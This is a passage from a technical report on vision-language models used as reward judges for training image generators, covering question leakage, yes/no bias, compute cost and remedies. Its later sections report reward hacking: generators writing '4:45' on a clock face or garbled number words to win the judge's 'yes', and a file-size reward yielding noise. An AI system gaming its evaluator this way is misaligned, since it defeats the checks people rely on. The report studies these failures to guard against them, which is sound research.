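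For training, Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-32B write detailed captions, typically 200 to 400 words long, for about 100,000 images. They used these captions as prompts and the same model, unchanged, as the judge. They trained two strong open generators, Z-Image and QwenImage-2512, with an algorithm that compares pictures within a group, as GRPO does, but keeps the sampler deterministic. Gemini 3 Flash then compared pictures that each generator made before and after training, using 2,000 new captions from the same source as prompts. It picked the trained Z-Image in 61.5% of comparisons and the original in 34.7%. For QwenImage-2512, the figures were 53.3% and 37.0%.

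Liu and colleagues also trained Z-Image on written scores from the same judge, a method they call InferScore. This changes how the judge's assessment becomes a number while keeping the judge, the generator and whole-prompt judging the same:

| Z-Image | Wins minus losses against the original | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 0.75 | 84.91 | 83.16 |
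| Trained on written scores | −3.3 points | 0.76 | 82.40 | 84.64 |
| Trained on PromptEcho | +26.8 points | 0.82 | 88.50 | 88.94 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result for written scores to ties. The judge often gave every picture in a group the same score, so the generator had nothing to learn from. The two identical VIEScore grades in the AlphaGRPO pilot show the same problem. The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that a reward can judge the whole prompt at once and still distinguish between pictures finely enough, so VIEScore's weak results are not good evidence against whole-prompt judging in general.

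Written grades don't always fail, though. In the Visual Jev experiment, they produced nearly all of the improvement. The size of the errors may explain the difference. Even a coarse grade can reflect an error as large as the wrong person in a picture, while strong generators working from long captions may produce pictures that differ only in small details. But no experiment has varied the size of the errors while keeping everything else the same.

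PromptEcho depends on a capable judge. With an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, the lead over the original Z-Image on the new captions was 18.3 points instead of 26.8, and GenEval reached only 0.77, although the score for short TIIF-Bench prompts was slightly higher (89.08). The judge also cannot reason before it assesses the picture, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. A yes-probability read from the first token of an answer has the same limitation. Liu and colleagues did not train a generator on a question-based reward for comparison, and the AlphaGRPO results come from different generators and prompts, so PromptEcho and DVReward cannot be ranked fairly.

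### The cost of the extra answers

Visual Jev uses about eight questions per task and 12 pictures per group, so its judge gives roughly 100 answers per group. A single question about the whole prompt would need 12. AlphaGRPO trains for 380 steps, each with 32 prompts and 14 pictures per prompt, or 448 pictures. If each prompt had 30 questions, the judge would give about 13,400 answers per step and 5.1 million in total, compared with about 170,000 in total for one question per picture.

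These counts exaggerate the difference in computation, because the judge processes each picture only once and each question adds only about 20 tokens. If a picture takes up 250 tokens, the judge processes about 270 tokens for one question and about 850 for 30 questions, which is roughly three times as many.

PromptEcho needs only one pass per picture, but that pass includes the entire prompt. A caption of 200 to 400 words contains roughly as many tokens as 15 to 25 of AlphaGRPO's questions. AlphaGRPO's judge uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, whereas PromptEcho's uses all 32 billion. Written grades can also be slow if the judge explains its reasons first, because it generates the explanation one token at a time, while it can answer yes/no questions in parallel.

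Good scheduling can hide much of the delay. In AlphaGRPO's first set-up, training waited 40.8 seconds for rewards. Placing a copy of the judge on every machine cut this to 7.28 seconds. Huang and colleagues then divided each batch into four parts, so that the judge could score one part while the generator made pictures for the next, and the wait became negligible. One of the eight GPUs in each machine was still reserved for the judge, or eight of the 64 GPUs in total.

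## Can the answer be decided before the judge looks at the image?

Separate questions are worth asking only if the answers depend on the picture, and sometimes they don't. *Question leakage* means that the wording or context of a question makes the desired answer likely whatever the picture shows. *Answer bias* means that the judge tends towards "yes" or "no" across questions in general. Both can weaken the training signal, though question leakage often does less harm than one might expect.

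### How a question gives away its answer

For each requirement, the language model writes a question to which the wanted answer is "yes". All the sample questions that Huang and colleagues publish for DVReward are written this way, even when the prompt says something should be absent. For "A blue vial is not glowing", the question is "Is the vial not glowing?" rather than the simpler "Is the vial glowing?" A judge that always said "yes" would give every picture full marks on these questions.

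Some questions contain their own answer. One of the quality questions for the same prompt is "Does the vial lack emissive lighting effects, confirming it is not glowing?" The second half states what the judge is supposed to find out. Other questions make assumptions that may be false. Asking whether the hull of the blue ship is plausible assumes the picture contains a ship. If the generator has drawn a whale, a judge that accepts the assumption may still answer "yes".

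The judge can also answer from world knowledge. It can answer yes to "Does the elephant have a trunk?" without looking at the image, because nearly all elephants have one. The question is useful only when the generator has left the trunk off, and then the judge has to rely on the image rather than on what it has learned about elephants. DVReward's question about whether a butterfly has plausible wings and a typical body has the same problem, though the risk is milder.

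Leakage can also occur when a model has memorised a test question and its answer during training, according to *LIME* (Zhu, Zang and colleagues, 2024), a cleaned-up benchmark for vision-language models. Memorised answers should matter less for a reward, because the generator's pictures are new.

The text around a question can leak the answer too. If the judge reads "a brown dog on a bench" before "Is the dog brown?", the text has already described the dog as brown. If the judge answers a list of questions in one conversation, an early "yes" may make later ones more likely. DVReward avoids this by sending the judge all the questions in parallel. Visual Jev gives the judge only the picture, the reference photographs and one question. In VQAScore, Lin and colleagues put the whole prompt inside the question, so the judge always sees it.

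### Asking without the picture

A blind test shows how much of an answer comes from the text. The tester asks the same question with no image, a blank image or an unrelated one, and records the yes-probability. If the question is "Is there a dog?" and the image shows an empty car park, the probability should be close to zero. If it stays at 0.9, the judge is not relying on the image.

A high blind score doesn't prove leakage. Nothing glows in a blank picture, so "yes" is a defensible answer to "Is the vial not glowing?" A low score can also be misleading. A judge may correctly answer "no" about the trunk when the picture is blank, because there is no elephant, yet answer "yes" for every picture of an elephant, with or without a trunk.

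A stricter test uses a near miss, a picture that fails only the requirement in question, such as an elephant with its trunk edited out. The benchmarks used in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) include BEAF, which applies this idea to whole objects by digitally removing them from pictures.

Researchers have long used blind tests in visual question answering, where models answer questions about images. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) recounts two early results. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues showed that models trained on a popular dataset could answer correctly from the question text alone, which motivated a balanced version that penalised guessing on yes/no questions. In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues showed that models did badly when the usual links between questions and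 answers changed between training and testing. By 2024, Zhu and colleagues were filtering out any question that text-only language models could answer without the image. This removed a significant number of questions from two science sets, ScienceQA and AI2D.

Models do poorly on some recent question sets when they can't see the image or video. Singla and colleagues asked six open models questions about 540 images, with and without the image. On the original questions, taken from existing benchmarks, accuracy was 40–69% with the image and 5–9% without it. In *SuperMemory-VQA*, Alam, Siam and colleagues (2026) gave a text-only model 1,017 multiple-choice questions about video recordings. It got 23.8% right, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

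These low scores don't carry over to rewards. The first test required open answers, which are hard to guess, and the second offered four options, with the correct answers balanced among them. In a question-based reward, the wanted answer is always "yes", so a judge that always said "yes" would match it every time without looking at the image. Only tests on images that fail the requirement can detect such a judge.

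In the hardest version of their test, Singla and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write questions from the image alone, so that the wording would reveal as little as possible. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0% on these. Part of the fall may come from harder or flawed questions, since human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of Gemini's answers. A reward can't use this method, because its questions have to be written before the images are generated.

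There is no known blind test of an image-generation reward. Huang and colleagues report none for DVReward, and Li and colleagues report none for Visual Jev. The closest is in the data for Visual Jev's judge, where some examples replace a reference photograph. This can change the right answer to a question about whether the generated person or object matches it. But Li and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy on these examples separately.

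### When a leaked question does harm

Suppose a list has N questions, and one of them gets the same score c for every picture. Let S be the sum of a picture's scores on the other questions. Under an arithmetic mean,

reward = (S + c) ÷ N

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes c:

reward − group mean = (S − mean of S) ÷ N

It then divides by the group's standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of S divided by N. The two divisions by N cancel:

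advantage = (S − mean of S) ÷ standard deviation of S

The advantages are the same as they would be without the leaked question, whether c is 0.5 or 0.99. The constant also cancels when the scores are multiplied, because the whole group shares that factor. With a geometric mean, the leaked question changes the root from the (N − 1)-th to the N-th, which slightly alters the spacing of the rewards but not their order.

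If the judge gives "Is the dog brown?" a yes-probability of 0.97 for every dog, the generator gains nothing from making the dog brown. A completely leaked question does the same damage as a missing one, because the requirement goes unchecked either way.

The cancellation depends on comparing pictures from the same prompt. Some training systems normalise rewards over a whole batch, which mixes prompts. Suppose two of prompt P's four questions leak and always score 1, while none of prompt Q's questions leak. For each prompt, the generator makes a weaker picture that averages 0.4 on the questions that don't leak and a better one that averages 0.6.

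| Picture | Average on sound questions | Reward | Advantage within its group | Advantage over the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, weaker | 0.4 | 0.70 | −1 | +0.51 |
| P, better | 0.6 | 0.80 | +1 | +1.18 |
| Q, weaker | 0.4 | 0.40 | −1 | −1.52 |
| Q, better | 0.6 | 0.60 | +1 | −0.17 |

When advantages are computed over the whole batch, the weaker picture for P gets a positive advantage and the better picture for Q gets a negative one. The generator learns to make more pictures like the weaker one for P only because P's questions were easier to guess.

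When a checklist score is only one part of the reward, as it was when Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, leakage combined with batch normalisation can also reduce the checklist's influence. In the example, the two pictures for P would differ by 0.2, or 2 of the batch's standard deviations, without leakage, but with leakage they differ by 0.1, or 0.68 standard deviations. The checklist then has about a third of the influence it would have without leakage on which picture gets the higher total, and the preference score has correspondingly more.

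DVReward can have a similar problem even though AlphaGRPO compares pictures within a group. It is the square root of the product of the mean semantic score and the mean quality score. A leaked semantic question reduces the differences between pictures' semantic scores but doesn't change their quality scores. Suppose a prompt has ten semantic questions. Picture A meets all ten requirements and gets 0.95 on each question. Picture B fails two and should get 0.05 on those, but it looks better.

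| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic mean, no leakage | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Semantic mean, one failed requirement leaked | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Quality mean | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| **Reward, no leakage** | **0.844** | 0.809 |
| **Reward, one failed requirement leaked** | 0.844 | **0.855** |

A single leaked question is enough to put the less faithful picture ahead. If every semantic question leaked, quality alone would decide the order.

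Partial leakage is harder to notice because the yes-probability may still depend on the image, but less than it should. If a clear success gets 0.95 and a clear failure gets 0.77 instead of 0.05, the gap between them shrinks from 0.90 to 0.18. When this question is averaged with sound ones, the requirement it tests has a fifth of its intended weight.

A partly leaked question can also measure the wrong thing. Suppose the judge gives 0.98 to the trunk question whenever there is an elephant and 0.05 when there isn't. In a group where only some pictures contain an elephant, the trunk score doesn't cancel, but it duplicates the score for "Is there an elephant?", so the elephant's presence counts twice and its trunk not at all. A blind test on a blank picture wouldn't reveal this, but a test on a near miss would, using a picture that has an elephant but where the correct answer to the trunk question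 is no.

### A lean towards "yes" or "no"

People tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the same tendency in text-only models. In a judge, this bias would affect the answers to every question on the list, including well-written ones.

The simplest way to describe answer bias is as a constant b added to the difference between the judge's "yes" and "no" logits:

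yes-probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(z(yes) − z(no) + b))

A positive b is a lean towards "yes" and a negative b is a lean towards "no". Adding 3 multiplies the odds of "yes" by e³, or about 20. A yes-probability of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, which become about 80 to 1, or 0.988. The table shows how a shift of 3 in either direction changes five scores:

| Without bias | Shifted by +3 | Shifted by −3 |
|---|---|---|
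| 0.05 | 0.514 | 0.003 |
| 0.20 | 0.834 | 0.012 |
| 0.50 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| 0.80 | 0.988 | 0.166 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.486 |

A constant shift keeps the scores in the same order, so it wouldn't matter if GRPO used only the ranking on a single question. But it changes the gaps between scores. A shift of +3 reduces the gap between 0.50 and 0.80 from 0.30 to 0.035. If this were the only question, dividing by the group's standard deviation would widen the gap again. But if the reward also includes a question whose score varies by 0.05 between the same two pictures because of noise, that noise grows from a sixth of the useful gap to more than the whole gap, and it can reverse the ranking. The shift reduces the effect of noise in the biased question's own logits along with the gap, so the danger comes mainly from scores that the shift compresses less.

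The direction of the bias affects what the generator learns. A bias towards "yes" widens the gap between 0.05 and 0.20 from 0.15 to 0.32, but almost closes the gap between 0.80 and 0.95. The generator's reward therefore rises a lot when a clear failure becomes a doubtful picture, but very little when a good picture gets better. A bias towards "no" has the opposite effect.

Rounding to 0 or 1 makes the problem worse. After a shift of +3, any picture that would have scored above 0.047 counts as a "yes", so most differences disappear.

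### Which way judges lean

Much of the evidence for a bias towards "yes" comes from older models. Chan and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model from 2023, on benchmarks made up of nearly identical pairs of prompts with opposite correct answers. On three of the six benchmarks, the model answered "yes" more than 90% of the time, although "yes" was correct only about half the time. They also counted how often the model got both prompts in a pair right, which a model that always answers "yes" can't do.

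Part of the bias comes from the last eight of the model's 32 layers, where the model gives a lot of weight to the fixed text that comes before the image. Moving this weight to the image and the question made the model say "yes" less often and more than doubled the share of Winoground pairs it got completely right. The same change did not improve results on MME, which mostly tests whether a model recognises things such as landmarks, artworks and scenes.

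Somewhat newer models show the same tendency. *VaPR* (2025) reports that fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" on the NaturalBench benchmark, even when the right answer was "no". Further training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced this tendency, and the models then answered "no" more often than "yes".

Huang and colleagues tested whether BAGEL could check its own pictures. Their one published example shows a hand holding scissors in the sun, with a shadow on the wall behind. When they asked BAGEL whether the picture matched the prompt, its response was that everything was fine. When they told it that the picture contained mistakes and asked for a list, its response was that the shadow's shape and position didn't fit the light or the scissors. They conclude that BAGEL tends to treat its pictures as correct, and that telling it about mistakes activates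 an ability it already has.

The example supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Huang and colleagues give no error rates and don't describe telling BAGEL that a *correct* picture contained mistakes. BAGEL might have found mistakes there too, in which case the instruction would have replaced a bias towards approval with a bias towards criticism, without making BAGEL any better at telling good pictures from bad ones.

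The AlphaGRPO paper's results for revised pictures offer some indirect evidence. Before AlphaGRPO training, letting BAGEL look for mistakes and redraw its pictures changed its scores by +2.3 on TIIF-Bench's short prompts, −0.1 on its long prompts and +2.3 on GenEval. Asking BAGEL to criticize its pictures evidently helped some of the time, but not reliably. DVReward uses a different model as its judge, so this pilot provides little evidence about bias in the reward itself.

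Before Li and colleagues trained it, the small judge in Visual Jev leaned toward "no". It correctly answered "no" to 94.67% of the test questions where "no" was right. Its balanced accuracy, which averages this figure with the one for "yes" cases, was 84.14%. This implies that it answered "yes" to only about 73.6% of the questions where "yes" was right (2 × 84.14 − 94.67 = 73.61), wrongly rejecting more than a quarter of the requirements that pictures met. The questions may be part of the reason, because many require both that a condition holds and that the people or objects match reference photographs, and a judge that leans toward "no" could give that answer on either ground.

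So we can't assume that a judge leans towards "yes". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested ten text-only models over 1.35 million trials and similarly found that yes-no bias was widespread but took a different form in each. The paper separates three things that a one-word answer combines: the model's actual verdict, a bias towards the word "yes" or "no", and a bias towards whichever option comes first in the question. VQAScore's question always ends "Please answer yes or no", which puts "yes" first. Asking again with the order reversed would be an easy way to check whether the order affects a particular judge.

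### Correcting the lean

The simplest remedy is to include questions whose right answer is "no". For a vial that shouldn't glow, the software can ask "Is the vial glowing?" and use 1 minus the yes-probability as the score. A judge that says "yes" to everything fails this question. The wording is also clearer than "Is the vial not glowing?", where "no" might mean "no, it isn't glowing". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* warns that a "yes" to some negative questions, such as those beginning "Don't you agree", can be ambiguous in a similar way. Developers can also add questions about things that should be absent from nearly every picture, and use the share of "yes" answers to measure the judge's bias toward "yes".

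Asking each question together with its opposite can go further and remove a constant bias. Let L be the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits. For an unbiased judge, L has some value s for "Is the dog brown?" and should be about −s for "Is the dog a colour other than brown?" A biased judge adds b to both, and subtracting one from the other removes it:

(L for the question − L for its opposite) ÷ 2 = ((s + b) − (−s + b)) ÷ 2 = s

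The subtraction has to use logits. A bias of +3 logits raises yes-probabilities of 0.50 and 0.80 to 0.953 and 0.988, and subtracting logits recovers the original values. Averaging the first question's yes-probability with 1 minus the second question's gives 0.50 and 0.577, which recovers only about a quarter of the original gap between 0.50 and 0.80.

This method assumes that the judge answers both questions equally well, which is doubtful. *PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 vision-language models on multiple-choice questions with changed wording and images. The models did worst on changes that altered the right answer, such as adding "not". Those models are now old, but if a newer judge has the same weakness, asking the opposite question may add more error than it removes.

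Paired questions also fail when they share a false assumption. If the picture has no dog, an accurate judge answers "no" both to "Is the dog brown?" and to "Is the dog a colour other than brown?" The two logits cancel, and the picture scores about 0.5. A picture with a white dog gets a clear "no" to the first question and a clear "yes" to the second, so it scores close to zero. The generator would score higher by leaving the dog out than by making it the wrong colour, unless the software applies DSG's rule that a question counts as "no" when the object it asks about is missing.

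Subtracting the blind score (the judge's yes-probability without the picture) to remove the influence of the text has no effect in GRPO when the reward is an arithmetic mean. The blind score is the same for every picture in the group, so it cancels, just as a leaked question does. Subtracting the blind *logit* before computing the probability does change the gaps between pictures. If the blind logit is +3 purely because of bias, this restores the scores the judge would have given without the bias.

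However, a blank picture also provides real evidence. For "Is there a dog?", a good judge might give a blank picture a logit difference of −4 because it plainly contains no dog. Subtracting −4 adds 4 to the logit of every real picture, which turns a score of 0.50 into 0.98 and creates the kind of lean the subtraction was supposed to remove. It seems safer to use blind scores as Zhu and colleagues did, to find bad questions and rewrite or drop them before training starts.

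Training the judge is the remedy with the best measurements. For Visual Jev, GPT-5.4 proposed a "yes" or "no" label for each combination of picture, reference photographs and question. Li and colleagues then checked the labels for consistency and had people verify them, leaving out cases with too little evidence or with disagreement between annotators. They trained a small set of added weights in Qwen3.5-4B on these labels and tested it on 936 examples. The published percentages make it possible to work out how many mistakes of each kind the judge made:

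| Qwen3.5-4B | Wrong "yes" (375 cases) | Wrong "no" (561 cases) | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 148 | 82.05% | 0.1332 |
| After 544 updates | 17 | 19 | 96.15% | 0.0356 |

Training removed 129 wrong "no" answers but only three wrong "yes" answers, so much of what the judge learned may have been to reject fewer correct pictures. Adding a constant to its "yes" logit would also have removed some of the wrong "no" answers, but it would have produced more wrong "yes" answers. Li and colleagues don't compare training with this adjustment, so it isn't clear how much of the gain required training.

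The choice of training loss made little difference. Li and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the answer word, which gave an accuracy of 96.05% and the same Brier score. Adding a penalty based on the Brier score gave slightly worse results (95.73% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.0391). The labels seem to have mattered more than the loss. *VaPR*'s models ended up favouring "no", so it is worth checking for both wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers after any such training.

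Judge training is the only one of these remedies that Li and colleagues used in a reward for an image generator. They used an earlier version of the judge, from update 136, for which they report balanced accuracy but no Brier score. The generator improved, but they didn't train another one on yes-probabilities from the untrained judge, so the experiment can't show how much correcting the judge contributed. Huang and colleagues used an uncorrected judge, and their generators improved too. Neither group trained a generator using paired opposite questions or corrections based on blind scores.

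## How do generators win a "yes" without doing what was asked?

Even a well-written question can reward the wrong picture, because there may be an easier way to get a "yes" than meeting the requirement. In *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025) wanted a picture of "An analog clock showing exactly 4:45". They asked the judge "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?" and searched for a picture with a high yes-probability. The search produced a clock with "4:45" written on its face instead of hands in the right position, and the judge scored it highly.

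This was search at generation time, not reinforcement learning, so the generator's weights never changed. The search works as follows:

1. The software starts several pictures from random noise.
2. The generator can jump from a noisy picture to a finished one in a few steps, and the software uses this ability to preview how each picture will turn out.
3. The judge answers the question about the preview, and the software computes the yes-probability from the "yes" and "no" logits.
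4. The software traces the score back to the noisy picture and changes the picture slightly to raise it.
5. At intervals, the software keeps the highest-scoring pictures, copies them and continues from there.

GRPO creates a similar pressure, because it also favours the pictures that score highest, whatever the reason. But it can only reinforce pictures that the generator already draws from time to time, whereas the search uses the judge's gradient, which can push a picture towards something the generator would almost never draw. A trick learned in training can also appear in any picture the generator makes afterwards, instead of spoiling just one as it does in a search.

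### Writing the number instead of drawing it

A similar trick had appeared two years earlier in an experiment from *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, in which Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. Their vision-language reward has LLaVA describe each picture, then measures how well the description covers the prompt. The generator learned to add writing that resembled the number instead of drawing the right number of animals. One published picture shows eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas".

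As in the clock case, the judge treated writing in the picture as evidence about the objects, although LLaVA was not answering a yes/no question here. Exploiting this weakness is known as a typographic attack. The training method, DDPO, doesn't use the judge's gradient. Like GRPO, it compares each picture's reward with the average for the same prompt and makes the better pictures more likely. A generator can therefore learn such a trick from its pictures' scores alone. A more current judge than LLaVA might not be misled by such garbled letters, but the clock case shows that legible writing could still mislead a judge in 2025.

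A reward can also fail when the measurement is accurate. Black and colleagues trained another generator to make pictures with large JPEG files. It eventually produced unrecognisable noise, which is hard to compress. The file sizes were measured correctly, but the reward didn't require the pictures to show anything.

Sabour and colleagues saw a milder case when they tried to generate a miniature forest inside a keyhole on a black background. The reward measured how dark the area outside the keyhole was. A weaker version of their search darkened that area but didn't reliably move the whole scene into the keyhole.

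In the clock case, the judge's "yes" is somewhere between wrong and literally correct. A clock with "4:45" on its face does show 4:45 in a sense, but hardly anyone who asks for an analog clock means that. Rewording the question can rule out an unwanted reading, but it doesn't help when the judge misreads the picture.

### How a rare trick becomes common

Suppose 2% of a generator's clocks have "4:45" written on them and 0.1% have their hands in the right position. The judge gives both kinds a yes-probability of 0.9 and every other clock 0.3. A group of 12 pictures has a 22% chance of including at least one clock with the writing, but only a 1.2% chance of including at least one with correctly positioned hands, so the generator will usually get its first high reward for the writing.

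That reward has a large effect. If one picture scores 0.9 and the other 11 score 0.3, the mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is about 0.166. The high-scoring picture then gets an advantage of +3.32, the highest possible in a group of 12, and each of the others gets −0.30.

After the update, the generator writes on its clocks slightly more often, so more groups contain a clock with writing on it and reinforce the trick again. Once nearly every clock has writing, a clock whose hands show the right time scores no higher than the rest, so the generator gets no further signal to set the hands correctly.

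Whether a generator learns the trick or the task depends partly on which it produces more often at the start. Before training, the generator used by Black and colleagues never managed "a dolphin riding a bike". They argue that training on this prompt alone would probably have achieved nothing, because no picture would have earned a useful reward. The generator got better at it by learning from other prompts. A trick could spread from one prompt to others in the same way.

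A generator may also move towards pictures that the judge can interpret more easily. In the same experiment, the generator was trained to draw animals riding bikes, playing chess and washing dishes, and nearly all its pictures became more like cartoons or artwork, although the reward did not specify a style. Black and colleagues suggest that such pictures may more often have been cartoons in the generator's original training data, or that LLaVA may recognise the content of simple cartoons more easily. They did not test which explanation is right.

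Training can also lead the generator to make pictures unlike those the judge learned from. GenEval 2 found that whole-prompt scores matched people's judgements less well for generators newer than the judge. Reinforcement learning could widen this mismatch, because it favours whichever unfamiliar pictures the judge overrates.

### Clearer wording or more questions

Sabour and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to make the question as explicit as possible and rule out particular tricks. For the clock, this could mean adding "Answer no if the time appears only in writing". Their standard question for a benchmark test similarly tells the judge to answer "no" if the image isn't in high definition.

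They found that explicit wording worked when there were only a few exceptions to rule out. With four or more conditions, it became brittle and the search got stuck on pictures that no small change would improve. One likely reason is that a single answer has to cover every condition. If a picture fails three conditions, fixing one should still leave the answer at "no", so the score may hardly change.

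The other remedy was to replace the question with three simpler ones and add up their scores. These ask whether the hour hand is between 4 and 5, whether the minute hand is on the 9, and whether the second hand is on the 12.

This takes more calls to the judge, but Sabour and colleagues found it "more robust in practice". They give no success rates for either remedy, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

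The table compares the two rewards for three clocks. It assumes that the writing fools the judge only when the question is about the time as a whole, and that all other answers are correct.

| Picture | "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?" | Sum over the three questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hands at 10:10, second hand at 12, "4:45" written on the face | 1 | 1 |
| Hands at 4:40, second hand at 12, no writing | 0 | 2 |
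| Hands at 4:45, second hand at 12, no writing | 1 | 3 |

When the reward uses only one question, the trick scores as high as the right answer, and the clock that is five minutes off scores nothing. Using three questions gives the trick the lowest score and a nearly correct clock a higher one, which further changes can improve on.

Splitting also makes a wrong picture less likely to get full marks by chance. Suppose all 12 pictures in a group are wrong, and each question has a 10% chance of getting a mistaken "yes". With one question, there is a 72% chance that at least one picture gets full marks. With three questions, a picture needs three mistaken answers to get full marks, so the chance falls to 1.2% if the mistakes are independent. GRPO would still favour whichever wrong picture got the most mistaken answers, but a picture that met some of the requirements would have a better chance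 of outscoring it.

The calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, but the same judge answers every question. If the judge can't read clock hands and relies on any digits in the picture, "4:45" could get a "yes" to all three questions, since the digits imply where each hand should be. The chance of a wrong picture with full marks then returns to 72%, and adding more questions with the same weakness wouldn't lower it.

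The usual ways of splitting a prompt wouldn't necessarily produce these three questions either. DSG would probably ask whether there is a clock, whether it is analog and whether it shows 4:45, and the last question has the original loophole. If "six turtles" is split into "Are there turtles?" and "Are there six turtles?", writing could still satisfy the second question. The clock questions work because someone translated the time into the positions of the hands. AlphaGRPO's instruction to ask about visible signs encourages this, but may add requirements the prompt doesn't contain, such as steam above every hot coffee.

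The clock questions have that problem too. Many analog clocks have no second hand, and such a clock would probably lose a third of the score even if its other hands were in the right place. The hour-hand question is also loose. At 4:45 the hour hand should be three quarters of the way from 4 to 5, but a hand just past 4 also passes.

### Checking with another judge

A held-out judge scores pictures but has no part in choosing or rewarding them. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the held-out judge's scores level off or fall, the generator may be exploiting the training judge.

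Yin and colleagues separate these roles in SHIP, which decides which generated pictures to release but doesn't train the generator. Qwen2.5-VL-7B selects the pictures, and Qwen3-VL-8B measures how good the selected ones are. Both judges answer the same atomic questions, and a picture's loss is 1 minus the geometric mean of its scores. In the main experiment, FLUX.1-dev makes up to 16 pictures for each GenEval 2 prompt. SHIP releases the first picture whose loss under the selecting judge is below a threshold, or nothing if no picture passes.

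One way to set the threshold is to pool all the individual pictures from a set of calibration prompts and look at the ones that would pass. Yin and colleagues did this with 400 prompts, aiming for an average held-out loss of at most 0.30. They then ran the system on 400 other prompts. The average held-out loss of the released pictures was 0.234 with up to four attempts per prompt, 0.278 with eight and 0.310 with 16. (The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.267 to 0.355, so it isn't clearly above the target.)

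SHIP instead runs the complete procedure on the calibration prompts and sets the threshold from the pictures it would release. With up to 16 attempts, this cut the held-out loss from 0.310 to 0.162. The stricter threshold also reduced the share of prompts that received a picture from 57.3% to 43.8%.

Yin and colleagues traced the rise in loss from 0.234 to 0.310 mainly to a change in which prompts received a picture, although it looks like reward hacking because more search led to worse results on the held-out judge. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 80% of their pictures passing, and half are hard, with 10% passing. With one attempt per prompt, hard prompts supply only 11% of the passing pictures. With 16 attempts, a hard prompt has an 81% chance of at least one pass, so hard prompts supply about 45% of the released pictures. Pictures that pass on hard prompts tend to be worse.

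The table separates this effect from the effect of choosing among pictures for the same prompt. All figures are average held-out losses with the pooled threshold and up to 16 attempts.

| Release rule | All passing pictures | Adjusted for which prompts get a release | Released pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First picture to pass | 0.211 | 0.319 | 0.310 |
| Best-scoring picture | 0.211 | 0.319 | 0.225 |

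The difference between the last two columns is more relevant to GRPO, which compares pictures from the same prompt. Choosing the picture that the selecting judge scored highest lowered the held-out loss from 0.319 to 0.225, so at this level of selection pressure, the chosen pictures were also better according to another judge. The loss would have risen if the highest scores had mostly gone to pictures that exploited the selecting judge's mistakes. Training applies far more pressure, because AlphaGRPO scores about 170,000 pictures and updates the generator throughout.

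Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL are related models, so they may share weaknesses. Yin and colleagues therefore repeated part of the test with InternVL3, which is from a different family. Across 12,800 pictures, the selecting judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.922 with Qwen3-VL's losses and 0.897 with InternVL3's. This is reassuring, but some of the agreement must come from both judges giving lower scores to harder prompts, and that part of the agreement doesn't help to compare pictures made from the same prompt.

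A held-out judge can also be wrong. In a related test with up to eight attempts, 70.7% of the required actions in the accepted pictures failed Qwen3-VL's check. But in the GenEval 2 study, people accepted far more of the requested actions than the judge's scores suggested. So some of the failures in Yin and colleagues' test may be Qwen3-VL's mistakes.

A second judge helps find mistakes peculiar to the first, but it doesn't reveal a loophole in the question. If both judges get the question "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?", both may accept the clock with the writing. Finding such a loophole takes differently worded questions or people who compare the picture with the original prompt.

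Yin and colleagues had two people check the released pictures without knowing which threshold had selected them. The annotators agreed on 88% of the requirements and then settled their disagreements. At least one requirement was unmet or uncertain in 38% of the pictures released with the pooled threshold, compared with 28% of those released with SHIP's threshold. People therefore saw the improvement found on the held-out judge too, though part of it came from releasing nothing for more of the hard prompts.

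### Comparing reward and quality during training

A test at the end of training can show that a generator got worse, but not when. To find out when, researchers can save the generator at regular intervals, make pictures for the same prompts with each saved version, and plot the training reward alongside a held-out score and people's preferences. When Ban and colleagues trained on preference scores alone, this kind of comparison showed the reward rising after quality had started to fall.

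Black and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on four prompts. They trained on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, and tracked a separate aesthetic score. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to drop within 25,000 reward calculations. They describe the problem as neither severe nor unreasonably fast. The aesthetic score doesn't measure the number of wolves, so it could reveal a loss of visual quality but not a trick that affected only the count.

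They found no general way to prevent the problem. For the pictures in their main experiments, they looked for the last version of each generator before it began to deteriorate. The usual alternative is a KL penalty, but they cite earlier research suggesting it may be no more effective than stopping early. AlphaGRPO sets this penalty to zero, so the length of training matters more.

AlphaGRPO's many prompts may offer some protection against such tricks. Black and colleagues' small test used four prompts, so each could come up thousands of times. AlphaGRPO draws 32 prompts at each of 380 steps, or 12,160 in total, from a pool of 19,500, so a typical prompt comes up once or not at all. The generator therefore has little chance to learn a trick that works for only one prompt, but it could still learn one that works for many, such as writing the requested number in the image.

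Sabour and colleagues' benchmark results allow a similar comparison for search. Their method used one judge to search for pictures, and a separate model, fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored the results on 600 prompts. With one version of the method, the score rose as the number of candidates increased:

| Candidates in the search | Independent score |
|---|---|
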